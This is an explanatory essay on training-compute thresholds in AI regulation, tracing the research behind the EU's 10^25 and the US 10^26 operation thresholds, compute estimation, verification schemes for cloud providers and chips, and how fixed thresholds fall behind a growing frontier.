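# What training-compute thresholds were meant to do, according to the researchers who proposed them

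## What a training-compute threshold is and the four functions it was given

A training-compute threshold is a number of computing operations set in a law or regulation. A developer that uses more operations than that to train an AI model takes on extra duties, which may include notifying the government, testing the model for dangerous abilities and protecting it against theft. The two best-known thresholds are 10^25 operations, in the European Union's AI Act, and 10^26, in a United States executive order of October 2023 that President Trump has since revoked.

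A fairly small group of researchers worked out the case for training-compute thresholds between 2023 and 2025. Most of them did not believe that the number of operations used to train a model measures how dangerous it is, but they wanted to count operations for other reasons.

### Counting operations

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, a very large collection of numbers, as the model processes data. Every adjustment takes a great deal of arithmetic, and training compute is the total amount of this arithmetic. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, prefer the word "operations" in legal texts because AI chips may not always work mainly in floating point.

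FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, which measures a machine's speed in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares an amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s is then the car's speed, and a slow car can cover a long distance if it drives long enough. The American executive order had one reporting rule for models above a certain amount of training compute and a separate one for computing clusters above a certain speed, whatever their owners ran on them.

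Heim and Koessler give a worked example with the A100, an Nvidia AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations a second. At full speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week (604,800 seconds) and about 2.4 × 10^21 in 90 days. At that rate, a single chip would need about 10,000 years to reach 10^26 operations, and a developer who wanted to reach it in 90 days would need about 41,000 chips. The real number would be higher because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

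Because these totals are so large, people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A developer could train ten models at the European line of 10^25 with the compute for one at the American line of 10^26. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that the compute behind notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, and had grown 350 million-fold in 13 years. At that rate, the compute for a typical large training run grows tenfold in about 20 months.

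Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text and other data. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes this as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, and regards most other techniques as ways to harness the resulting intelligence. Post-training is all the later training that improves the model, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces what scores well. Much of a model's skill at writing code or solving science problems comes from post-training, as does the way it responds to users. When researchers first proposed thresholds, pre-training took nearly all the compute, and a published estimate of "training compute" usually meant the final pre-training run alone. The count excludes the compute used for inference,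 when the finished model answers its users.

### Why policy researchers took an interest

A legal threshold in operations makes sense only if operations are connected with what a model can do, and the evidence for that connection came from scaling laws. Researchers score a language model by its loss, a measure of its error when it predicts text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, compared the losses of models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Where the developer chose the model's size well and had enough data, loss L fell with compute C as a power law, L = (c/C)^0.05, with c a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11 percent. These gains are modest, but the relation held over eight orders of magnitude, and design details such as the number of layers made little difference. *Training Compute-Optimal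 Large Language Models* (2022) revised the advice on model size after tests on more than 400 models: a developer who doubles a model's size should also double its data. Chinchilla, the model that tested this rule, had a quarter of the parameters of an earlier model, Gopher, and four times the data, and it performed better with the same compute. So compute predicts performance well only among developers who use it about equally well, and the laws concern pre-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still recommends loss for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training, and notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

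This meant that regulators could learn something about a model before it was built from the number of operations planned for its training. Compute also has practical advantages over data and algorithms, the other two technical ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, whereas a chip that one company is using is unavailable to everyone else. Sastry and colleagues add that large training runs need data centres that are hard to hide, that operations are easy to count, and that very few firms can make the most advanced chips.

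Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used the connection to suggest a possible legal definition in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They wrote that one simple approach would be to treat any broadly capable model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP", as one that might have seriously dangerous capabilities. They offered this in an appendix as one of several options and said they had no definite recommendation.

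The paper has 24 authors. Its lead author worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, and others worked at universities, at policy institutes such as the Center for a New American Security, and at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Six of the 24 also signed the paper by Sastry and colleagues the following year. Heim, a co-author of that second paper, then wrote a detailed defence of thresholds with Koessler, a colleague at the Centre. This was a small group, and some of its members worked for companies that the rules would bind. Anderljung and colleagues warned more generally that regulation informed by private-sector expertise could favour industry. They also said that being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim, so it would be wrong to credit all 24 with one view of thresholds.

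Writers use "frontier" in two ways. In the ordinary sense, the frontier is the set of the most capable models that exist at a given time. Anderljung and colleagues use "frontier AI" for highly capable general models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A model can be at the frontier in the ordinary sense and turn out, after testing, to be harmless. The frontier in the ordinary sense also moves at an uneven speed. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used figures that OpenAI had published for its own models and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

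### The four functions

The researchers wanted a threshold to act as an initial filter, an easy way to select models for closer study. Decisions about what to do with those models would rest on better evidence, such as capability evaluations, which test what a trained model can do.

They also wanted the threshold to limit the rules to well-funded developers. Compute is expensive, so a high enough threshold exempts start-ups and university laboratories. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists this relief for smaller training runs among the method's key advantages.

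Another attraction was that companies can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test, because they plan large training runs in detail.

Finally, the threshold could help identify frontier models. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that regulators might, at least at first, look for models trained with a very large amount of compute, since these were likely to be state of the art.

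Heim and Koessler use the word "function" only for the filter. They treat early availability and the link to cost as features that make compute suitable as a filter. The four are still worth separating because a threshold can lose one and keep the others. For example, cheaper chips let smaller developers cross a fixed threshold, but they don't make training compute any harder to know in advance.

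A threshold used as a filter needs some connection between compute and risk, or it would pick out models no more worth studying than the rest. That connection can be much weaker than the one critics often attribute to supporters of thresholds, in which a model's danger rises in proportion to the operations used to train it. The critics have some grounds, since Heim and Koessler list "risk-tracking" first among compute's useful features, and Anderljung and colleagues saw good reason to expect that more FLOP makes dangerous capabilities more likely. But Heim and Koessler also call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk" and would not let it settle which mitigation measures, such as stronger security or limits on release, a developer must finally adopt. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is more reserved, suggesting that if lawmakers use these thresholds at all, they may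 work best as a low-cost initial screen.

A hypothetical model, Heron, shows how a threshold can serve some of its functions much better than others. Its developer plans to train a network with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which gives 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26 operations. This is 20% above a threshold of 10^26, and the developer can calculate it and report it to a regulator months before training starts. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so Heron's training run would cost about $84 million, and a company that can spend that much can also pay for safety tests. The compute figure is a good early signal that Heron needs scrutiny, and protection against theft during training.

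Whether training compute of 1.2 × 10^26 operations places Heron at the frontier depends on the date. In July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model at 10^26, so Heron would have used more compute than any known model. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model estimated to have passed that mark was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI's median projection is around 30 such models by the start of 2027, when the same compute would no longer set Heron apart.

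Now suppose the developer finishes pre-training and makes two versions of the model. It fine-tunes one to answer questions about electricity bills and offers it only through its own website, where staff can watch for misuse and switch it off. It fine-tunes the other to find and exploit security holes in software, then publishes the parameters for anyone to download. Fine-tuning of this sort might add one percent to the compute, so the total for each version is still about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The second version could do serious harm in the wrong hands and the first probably could not, but training compute doesn't distinguish them. Capability evaluations, together with information about how the developer released each version, would.

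A regulator who used the threshold as a filter would examine both versions and could then exempt the billing assistant from further scrutiny. Treating the operation count as a measure of risk would instead mean putting equal burdens on the two. The regulator would also have to rate a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations as half as dangerous as either, although by Kaplan and colleagues' exponent its loss would be only about 3.5 percent higher.

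## 2020 to 2023: a number known before training and checkable from outside

The developer of Heron could calculate its training compute months before there was a model to examine. Researchers already wanted an early figure like this before any of them had proposed a legal threshold. Outsiders usually learned about a new AI system when a company released it, and they had little information beyond the company's own description. Four papers from 2020 to 2023 suggested that compute could help with this, though only one named a level at which extra duties should begin.

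### Measurement without a threshold

By 2020, AI companies had published many ethical principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies followed them. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence can show to be more or less likely. The paper's 59 authors included Markus Anderljung and Girish Sastry, who later led papers that argued for regulating through compute, and Sara Hooker, who published a critique of compute thresholds in 2024.

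Compute suited this purpose because data centres already track how much their machines are used. Brundage and colleagues imagined an auditor finding that a company has much more computing power than it reports using on the audited project. The auditor could then ask what the company did with the rest, and might discover unreported work. Employees could use the same records to check whether their employer was acting responsibly.

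Researchers often published compute figures alongside their models, but the figures were hard to compare because each team counted in its own way. An 8-bit operation needs much less hardware than a 64-bit one, so two projects with equal operation counts might have used very different amounts of hardware. A team that started from an existing model also had to decide whether to count that model's training. Brundage and colleagues recommended that at least one laboratory account for a single project's compute in great detail and report whether others could do the same. They did not want to require comprehensive reporting from everyone, were unsure who should see the results, and proposed no threshold.

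*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) focused more on early warning. Jess Whittlestone worked at a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, and Jack Clark, also one of the 59, worked at the AI company Anthropic. They argued that face recognition and fake video had surprised governments despite years of research. They thought that tracking inputs such as compute, data and funding might give warning sooner than testing finished systems. For language models, they saw a direct relationship between compute and the potential for benefit and harm, citing the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues. A government that knew who was using large amounts of compute could therefore guess who would soon have highly capable systems.

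Whittlestone and Clark expected officials to get much of this information by reading research papers and estimating the compute behind each result. They did not want governments to have privileged access to companies' intellectual property. Relying on papers would have made monitoring cheap and unintrusive. But a paper normally appears after its authors have trained the model, so officials could use it to anticipate the next system, not the one it describes. Their proposal, too, set no threshold, and it would not have placed any obligations on companies for using a great deal of compute.

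### Working out the figure in advance

A warning about a particular model before training has to come from the developer's plans. The estimate behind Heron's figure works for any standard language model with N parameters and T training tokens:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × T

During training, the model processes each token in two passes. In the forward pass, it makes a prediction, using each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as much arithmetic. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compares this estimate with a detailed count of the operations in each component of a model, for several model sizes, and finds only small differences.

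Suppose Heron's developer had planned to use 15 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion. With one trillion parameters, the estimate is 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25 operations. That is nine times the European threshold and 10 percent below the American one. The developer needs only the parameter count and the token count to make this estimate, and it has to choose both before it can book the chips.

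The multiplier of six is an approximation. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions of AI training, gives a typical range of five to eight. That range puts the smaller version of Heron between 7.5 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so whether the model crossed 10^26 could depend on the multiplier. For most models, the choice of multiplier makes no difference. *ÜberWeb* (2026) puts Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, at 1.7 × 10^24 operations, and even a multiplier of eight would leave it far below both thresholds.

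The model's design can matter much more. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) explains that the formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and *ÜberWeb* counts only those. If Heron used a tenth of its parameters at a time, the estimate would fall to 9 × 10^24, which is also below the European threshold, and an outsider who knew only the model's total size would overestimate the compute tenfold. Reinforcement learning also needs a separate count. This mattered less when legislators were drafting the EU's AI Act because pre-training then took 90 to 99 percent of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*.

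Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, as in the A100 example. The A100's successor, the H100, performs about 10^15 operations a second, so the smaller Heron would need about 11,600 H100s running at full speed for 90 days. The European Commission accepts either approach in its 2025 guidelines, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner in *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*.

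Heim and Koessler list ease of measurement among the main attractions of compute. It is a single number that is easy to calculate, whereas a score on a capability test loses its meaning as the test becomes outdated. Brundage and colleagues described difficulties with measurement, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* acknowledges that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. The disagreement is mostly about how much precision is needed. An auditor comparing two projects needs careful accounts, while a regulator checking whether a model is above 10^26 can usually manage with the right order of magnitude. Heim and Koessler say the exact method is not critical while the compute of large training runs grows so quickly. That is reasonable for most models, but for one just below the threshold, at 9 × 10^25, the law would have to specify how to count.

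### What a government or developer can do with early notice

The most urgent reason to know a model's training compute early is the risk of theft. Anyone who copies the files containing a model's parameters has the model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, pointed out that people could then copy the parameters again without detection and run the model on consumer hardware. A partly trained model can also be worth stealing, so the developer needs strong security from the day training starts. Heim and Koessler suggest that developers tie such precautions to the planned amount of compute.

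Early notice also gives officials time. The American executive order required companies to tell the government about planned and ongoing development of models above 10^26 operations, and to report how they would protect the parameters. Under the European rules, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it. The Commission considers this reasonable because training a large model "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources" (quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*). *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, says that without such notice a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

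Capability evaluations cannot provide this notice because there is no model to evaluate before training. Developers can usefully test partly trained versions, but once a version shows a dangerous ability, a thief can already take it. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that companies could share the expected dates and compute of a training run and the expected capability level of the model. Companies can calculate the compute from their plans, but before training they can only forecast the capability level.

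This also limits what a regulator can learn from the compute figure. Shavit warned in 2023 that extrapolations from scaling laws could not yet reliably predict what models would be able to do. Heim and Koessler would tie precautions to the figure and let the developer drop them later if they prove unnecessary. This works well for security, which costs the developer some money and causes some inconvenience. The case for banning a training run on the same evidence would be much weaker, because nobody would find out whether the ban had been needed.

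### Checking the figure without seeing the model

A developer's estimate is reliable only if the developer is honest. Shavit, then at Harvard, looked for a way to check that would work even between rival governments, and took the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or material for bombs, so the agency's inspectors have to establish which one a country is making. The same chips can likewise produce harmful or harmless AI models, so Shavit wanted inspectors to be able to reconstruct how owners had used their chips.

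Under the scheme, a program built into each chip periodically copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and computes a hash of it, a short code that identifies the data without revealing them. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including its data, its settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors then choose chips at random and read the stored codes, and the developer must produce the matching training record for each code. To check that a record is genuine, the two sides would rerun short stretches of the training on computers that both trust, so that the inspectors never see the developer's data directly. They can then use a genuine record to establish the total training compute and other facts, such as whether the training data included code for cyberattacks.

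Large training runs are much easier to catch this way than small ones because they occupy more chips. Shavit calculated that a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations would take about 4,030 H100s working for a year. If a company owned 100,000 such chips, about 4 percent of them would carry evidence of the run, and 60 random inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, would occupy only ten chips for a year, and inspectors would need to examine about 24,300 chips a year to have the same chance. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor the whole world for runs of around 10^25 operations, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. By comparison, the atomic energy agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

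Shavit's calculations therefore need a threshold, which the paper calls H. Shavit left the choice of H to future research because compute is only weakly linked to capabilities. The method would reliably catch only runs of at least 2H. A code stored before the run reached H does not show a violation, because the developer could have stopped there, so inspectors need a long stretch of training beyond the limit. Shavit thought that missing a smaller violation might do little harm, since even doubling the compute reduces a model's loss only slightly.

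The scheme was more a research agenda than a working system, and Shavit acknowledged its problems. Nobody had a proven method for detecting a forged training record. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features. The same kinds of chips also ran climate models and other non-AI work.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, based their proposal on billing information that already existed. Many developers rent chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which usually charge by the chip-hour. From the chip type and the hours billed, a provider can calculate the most operations the customer could have performed, without access to the customer's code, data or model.

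Egan and Heim borrowed the rest of their proposal from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to verify their clients' identities. When a customer's use of compute passed a certain amount, the cloud provider would have to identify the customer and its ultimate owner, keep records, and tell the US government if the customer fitted a high-risk profile. Part of the motive was export control. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese firms could still rent them remotely. A government cannot recall a chip after export, but a provider can cut off remote access at any time.

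Egan and Heim explicitly proposed a threshold. They suggested starting it at about the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which had cost an estimated $50 million. They expected the threshold to cover only a handful of models at first and wanted the government to review it regularly with industry. Their paper appeared in October 2023, the same month as the executive order.

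Billing records put an upper limit on training compute. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total use may be two to four times the compute of the training run itself, because developers also run experiments and refine the model. Suppose a provider's records show that Heron's developer rented enough chips for 3 × 10^26 operations, and the developer declares that training took 9 × 10^25. The declaration may be true, with the rest spent on experiments, or the training run may have been twice as large as declared, and the bill would not show which. The provider could rule out a run above 10^26 operations if the developer had rented only enough chips for 5 × 10^25 and had used no others.

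Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, which customers have to specify when they order. Egan and Heim hoped such details would help cloud providers distinguish training from inference, but said the methods needed more research. Some cloud companies sell services that make it technically impossible for them to see what a customer is doing.

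A dishonest developer could try to stay below a threshold by spreading its compute across several accounts or providers. Egan and Heim describe how some bank customers similarly split large sums into smaller ones when banks had to report transactions above $10,000. Providers would have to compare records to notice, which might conflict with American antitrust law, although cryptographic methods could help them identify a shared customer without exposing the rest of their customer lists.

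The greater difficulty is that some of the largest developers own their data centres. Google, for example, both sells cloud computing and develops frontier models. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies might monitor and record their own use under the same rules, but they would then be checking themselves. Outside verification would need something closer to Shavit's inspections.

### When the plan changes

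Egan and Heim also objected to their own scheme on the grounds that the provider may not know in advance which customers will cross the threshold. Nobody knows exactly how much compute a training run will use until it ends, because the developer may stop early if the results are poor or carry on if they are good.

They replied that providers usually know about large customers in advance. Developers have to request thousands of advanced chips ahead of time because they are hard to obtain, and orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually involve negotiations with a sales team. Where the total is uncertain, the provider can track the customer's chip-hours and issue warnings, for example at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without completing the identity checks, the provider would end its access.

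For example, the smaller Heron's 11,600 chips perform about 10^24 operations a day at full speed, so with a threshold of 10^26 the warnings would come on days 50 and 80. The developer plans to finish on day 90. If it continues, it would cross the threshold on day 100, so the provider would have had 50 days since the first warning to check who the customer is.

That is enough time for an identity check, but security is harder. Because the developer planned to stay below the threshold, it may have started training without the protections that the law requires above it, leaving a valuable model exposed for weeks. A government could reduce this risk by asking for protections at one of the warning levels, but this would also cover some models that never reach the threshold.

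Egan and Heim expected such cases to be rare. They thought most customers would use far less compute than the threshold and a few would use far more, because AI projects differ in size by orders of magnitude and large ones are very expensive. They gave no figures on how many developers were close to the threshold in 2023. Their expectation is plausible for most customers, since a developer that plans to use 10^24 operations would need a hundred times as much compute to reach 10^26, and could not get it without placing a much larger order.

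## 2023 to mid-2024: setting the threshold at the frontier

Egan and Heim wanted their threshold to start at about the compute used to train GPT-4, which would have placed it at the frontier of October 2023. Anderljung and colleagues had explained three months earlier why nobody could work out how much compute a dangerous model needs and set the threshold there instead. Their reasons help explain the thresholds that became law over the following year, 10^26 in the United States and 10^25 in the European Union.

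### Capabilities that appear without warning

A language model's loss falls smoothly as its developer uses more compute, but its skill at a particular task can jump. Anderljung and colleagues give the examples of unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and doing modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Small models could hardly do these tasks, and larger ones suddenly could. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication. Nobody could have predicted from the loss curve that scores would rise well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations, the figure given in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

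Some researchers suspect that the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right about 3 percent of the time. At 80 percent accuracy per digit, this rises to 33 percent, and at 95 percent, to 77 percent. Accuracy per digit has less than doubled, but a tester who counts only completely correct answers sees the score rise to about 25 times what it was.

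Anderljung and colleagues do not think smoother scores solve the problem of prediction. People often care about the all-or-nothing result, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, and nobody knows in advance which smoother score would predict it. This reply is convincing for most of the dangers they had in mind. Instructions for a weapon are useless if one essential step is wrong, and a regulator can't use the loss to predict when a model will first get every step right.

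Surprises can also come after release. Users discovered that language models solve more problems if the prompt tells them to reason step by step, and developers made models more capable by connecting them to calculators and search engines. Years after GPT-3 came out, one user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Developers cannot test a general model on every task that users might try.

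Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulators should not wait for proof of danger. They did not think any model in use in 2023 had capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety, but they considered it prudent to assume that the next generation might, so they suggested that regulators look for very large training runs. In a footnote, they added that these runs might be larger than any before, and cited an estimate that 10^26 operations would be enough. The number therefore came from the size of the largest existing training runs, not from a calculation of how much compute a dangerous model needs.

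### The search for a legal definition

The phrase "next-generation model" is too vague for a statute. In their appendix, Anderljung and colleagues set out requirements for a legal definition. It should cover only models that there is good reason to think are dangerous, and developers should be able to tell before training whether a planned model falls under it. It should also be precise, easy for non-experts to apply, inexpensive to check and flexible enough to handle technical change. They found no fully satisfactory definition.

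A definition based on dangerous capabilities would fit the purpose of the law best. But officials would have to judge how likely a model was to be dangerous before they knew whether the rules applied to it, and nobody had a rigorous way to do that before training. Anderljung and colleagues considered letting an expert regulator keep a list of dangerous capabilities. The regulator could revise the list as it gained experience, but might also lengthen it until it burdened harmless work.

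Some of the 24 authors preferred to define frontier development by its aim of producing new and broad capabilities. A law could do this, without anyone first assessing danger, by covering models that use more training compute than any system already in use. But it would then cover a very large harmless model and leave out a dangerous one that only equalled its predecessors. The authors did not settle this disagreement and asked for further discussion.

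They also considered exempting any model likely to perform worse than one that tests had shown to have no dangerous capabilities. Fewer models would need scrutiny as regulators learned more. But a new model trained with less compute and data than the harmless one might still outperform it because of a better algorithm. To notice this, a regulator would need technical details that companies guard closely.

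A compute threshold avoids these judgements, which is why 10^26 appeared in the appendix as an example. Anderljung and colleagues warned that algorithms improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, and increasingly dangerous models would fall below a fixed threshold. They suggested lowering the threshold by a formula based on how well new models do on standard tests. American law already adjusts many sums of money for inflation in a similar way.

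Openly published models create a different gap. One developer could train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publish its parameters, and another could continue the training with 3 × 10^25 more. The finished model would have used 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is over a threshold of 10^26, although neither developer would have crossed it alone. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that minimal requirements for publishing models start one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold, which here would be 10^25 or 10^24.

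They expected any definition to cover too many models, so they wanted clear exemptions. One possibility was to exempt every model trained with less than 10^26 operations, a level they thought would cost close to $100 million or more in compute alone. Small developers would then know that the rules did not apply to them, and lawmakers could decide later which of the larger models to regulate. The American and European laws instead used compute thresholds as triggers, which put duties on the developer of every model above the line.

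### The American threshold: 10^26

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, contained the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. As Heim and Koessler quote it, the order applied its reporting rules to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. It also required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly, so the number was meant to be temporary.

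The order set a second, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins. Such a model might help someone design a pathogen despite being trained with a thousandth of the compute of a large language model. By July 2024, researchers had estimated that one biological model was above this threshold.

Heim and Koessler were unsure whether the biological threshold made sense. Researchers had published much less on scaling laws for biology than for language, and data quality matters much more for specialised tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, than for general models. Such tools also need roughly a hundred times less compute than general models, so many more organisations can build them. At the speed of the A100 chip, 10^23 operations would take about 41 chips running for 90 days and, at Heim and Koessler's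 prices, cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory could afford. The biological threshold could therefore give early notice of a project, but it could not confine the rules to rich companies as the general threshold did.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. According to public estimates, the first model above the general threshold was Grok-3, released a month later, so no company released one while the order was in force. The threshold may still have had an effect, because the order also covered models still in training and could have applied to Grok-3 before its release.

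The 10^26 threshold outlasted the order and, according to the Washington think tank CSIS in *Toward a Federal Framework*, remains the reference point for most state bills on frontier AI. California and New York both use it in their laws, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining frontier model*, and combine it with a test of the developer's revenue.

### The European threshold: 10^25

European negotiators were working on the AI Act's rules for general models around the same time, and CSIS describes the American figure as a benchmark for them. They set their threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the Act on 13 June 2024. In July, Inflection-2 was the only model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported exceeding the threshold. Outside estimates also put Gemini Ultra, GPT-4 and Inflection-2.5 above it, and Heim and Koessler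 thought there might be a handful more.

The threshold helps determine which models count as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples of such risks, including easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and large-scale disinformation. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition compares a model with other models, much like the one some of Anderljung's co-authors preferred.

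Comparing capabilities takes time, so Article 51 presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission. Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The provider can contest the presumption under Article 52. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10^25 operations on a model with far too many parameters for its data, a mistake the Chinchilla experiments exposed. The model might perform no better than others trained with a fraction of the compute. The company still has to notify the Commission, but it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general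 purpose AI models* (2025), the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. If the company succeeds, Heim and Koessler expect it could stop the extra evaluations and drop the precautions it had taken.

This procedure partly solves the problem that a definition based on danger posed for Anderljung and colleagues. The presumption works as an initial filter, using compute to determine which providers must come forward, so officials do not need to assess capabilities first. They consider capabilities afterwards, when there is a model to test, and the provider must produce the evidence.

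The Commission may also add a model below 10^25 operations to the category, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model above the threshold. The criteria, in Annex XIII, include the number of parameters, the quality and quantity of the data, and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. A small developer in Europe therefore has no guarantee like the one that the exemption proposed in 2023 would have given.

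### Above, at or below the frontier

Heim and Koessler compared the two laws by where each threshold fell relative to the models that existed in mid-2024. They distinguished three positions and gave a compute range for each.

A threshold above the frontier, between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, would apply only to models larger than any that existed. The researchers thought these models matter most because they may have dangerous capabilities that nobody has seen before. A government that looks closely at the newest models also learns what smaller companies are likely to build later. There are few such models, so oversight costs little. The American order took this approach, and the risk was that an existing model might already be dangerous and would not be covered. For example, the order's threshold would not have covered GPT-4 even if a user had found a way to make it much more useful to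 an attacker.

At the frontier, which Heim and Koessler put between 10^25 and 10^26, a threshold also covers the best models already in use. Some of these showed early signs of dangerous capabilities. Their developers had reported that the models were not dangerous, but Heim and Koessler thought governments might want to check those reports and ensure that every company at this level ran the tests. Europe set its threshold here, which is more burdensome than the American choice because it covers more models, some of which will turn out to be harmless.

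The most cautious option was a threshold below the frontier, between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. It would leave a wide margin of safety, since researchers did not fully know what even these models could do. But it would require many companies to assess models that later proved harmless, and officials to read and verify all the reports. Neither law went this low. Heim and Koessler thought such a threshold could become justified if society failed to adapt to more capable models.

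These ranges define the frontier by compute alone. If an unusually efficient developer trained a model as capable as the best ones with 8 × 10^24 operations, Heim and Koessler's scheme would still place it below the frontier. In 2024 the scheme was a reasonable approximation because the leading models had also used the most compute.

Improvements made after pre-training make it harder to choose a threshold. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that techniques such as fine-tuning can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They therefore advised regulators to judge a level of compute by the finished products it makes possible, such as ChatGPT. They also suggested that regulators might set the threshold about one order of magnitude lower to allow for later improvements. For example, a regulator worried about what models trained with 10^26 operations can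 do would set the threshold at 10^25.

On this reasoning, a government should have chosen 10^25 in 2024 only if it believed models like GPT-4 already needed oversight, and 10^26 only if it saw nothing worrying in any existing model, even after all the improvements developers could add. The tenfold difference between the two laws would then reflect a disagreement about GPT-4 and its rivals. Heim and Koessler were describing how lawmakers ought to reason, and they may not have done so.

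The two laws don't fit another of Heim and Koessler's principles well. They wrote that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should come with a higher threshold, because mistakes about which models to include are then more serious. The European Act requires providers to reduce risks as well as report on them, yet it set a lower threshold than the American order, which mainly required reports. The Act partly makes up for this by letting providers contest the presumption, which can free them from the duties after the first notification. Heim and Koessler thought the American order should have offered a similar option.

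### A fixed number and a moving frontier

Each of these positions describes a threshold at one moment. The compute behind notable models had been growing about tenfold every 20 months, so a fixed number would not stay in the same place relative to them. If that growth had continued from July 2024, Heim and Koessler's ranges would have moved up by a factor of ten by March 2026:

| Position of the threshold | Range in July 2024 (operations) | Range in March 2026 at the same growth rate |
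|---|---|---|
| Above the frontier | 10^26 to 10^27 | 10^27 to 10^28 |
| At the frontier | 10^25 to 10^26 | 10^26 to 10^27 |
| Below the frontier | 10^24 to 10^25 | 10^25 to 10^26 |

At the growth rate the table assumes, the American threshold would have gone from above the frontier to the frontier itself, and the European threshold from the frontier to below it, without any change to either law. The European Union would have ended up with the cautious policy that its lawmakers had not chosen in 2024. Actual growth was less regular, and some leading models of 2026 used less than 10^26 operations. Even so, according to CSIS, Epoch AI estimated by May 2026 that three models were above 10^26. A model just above 10^25 was no longer among the largest.

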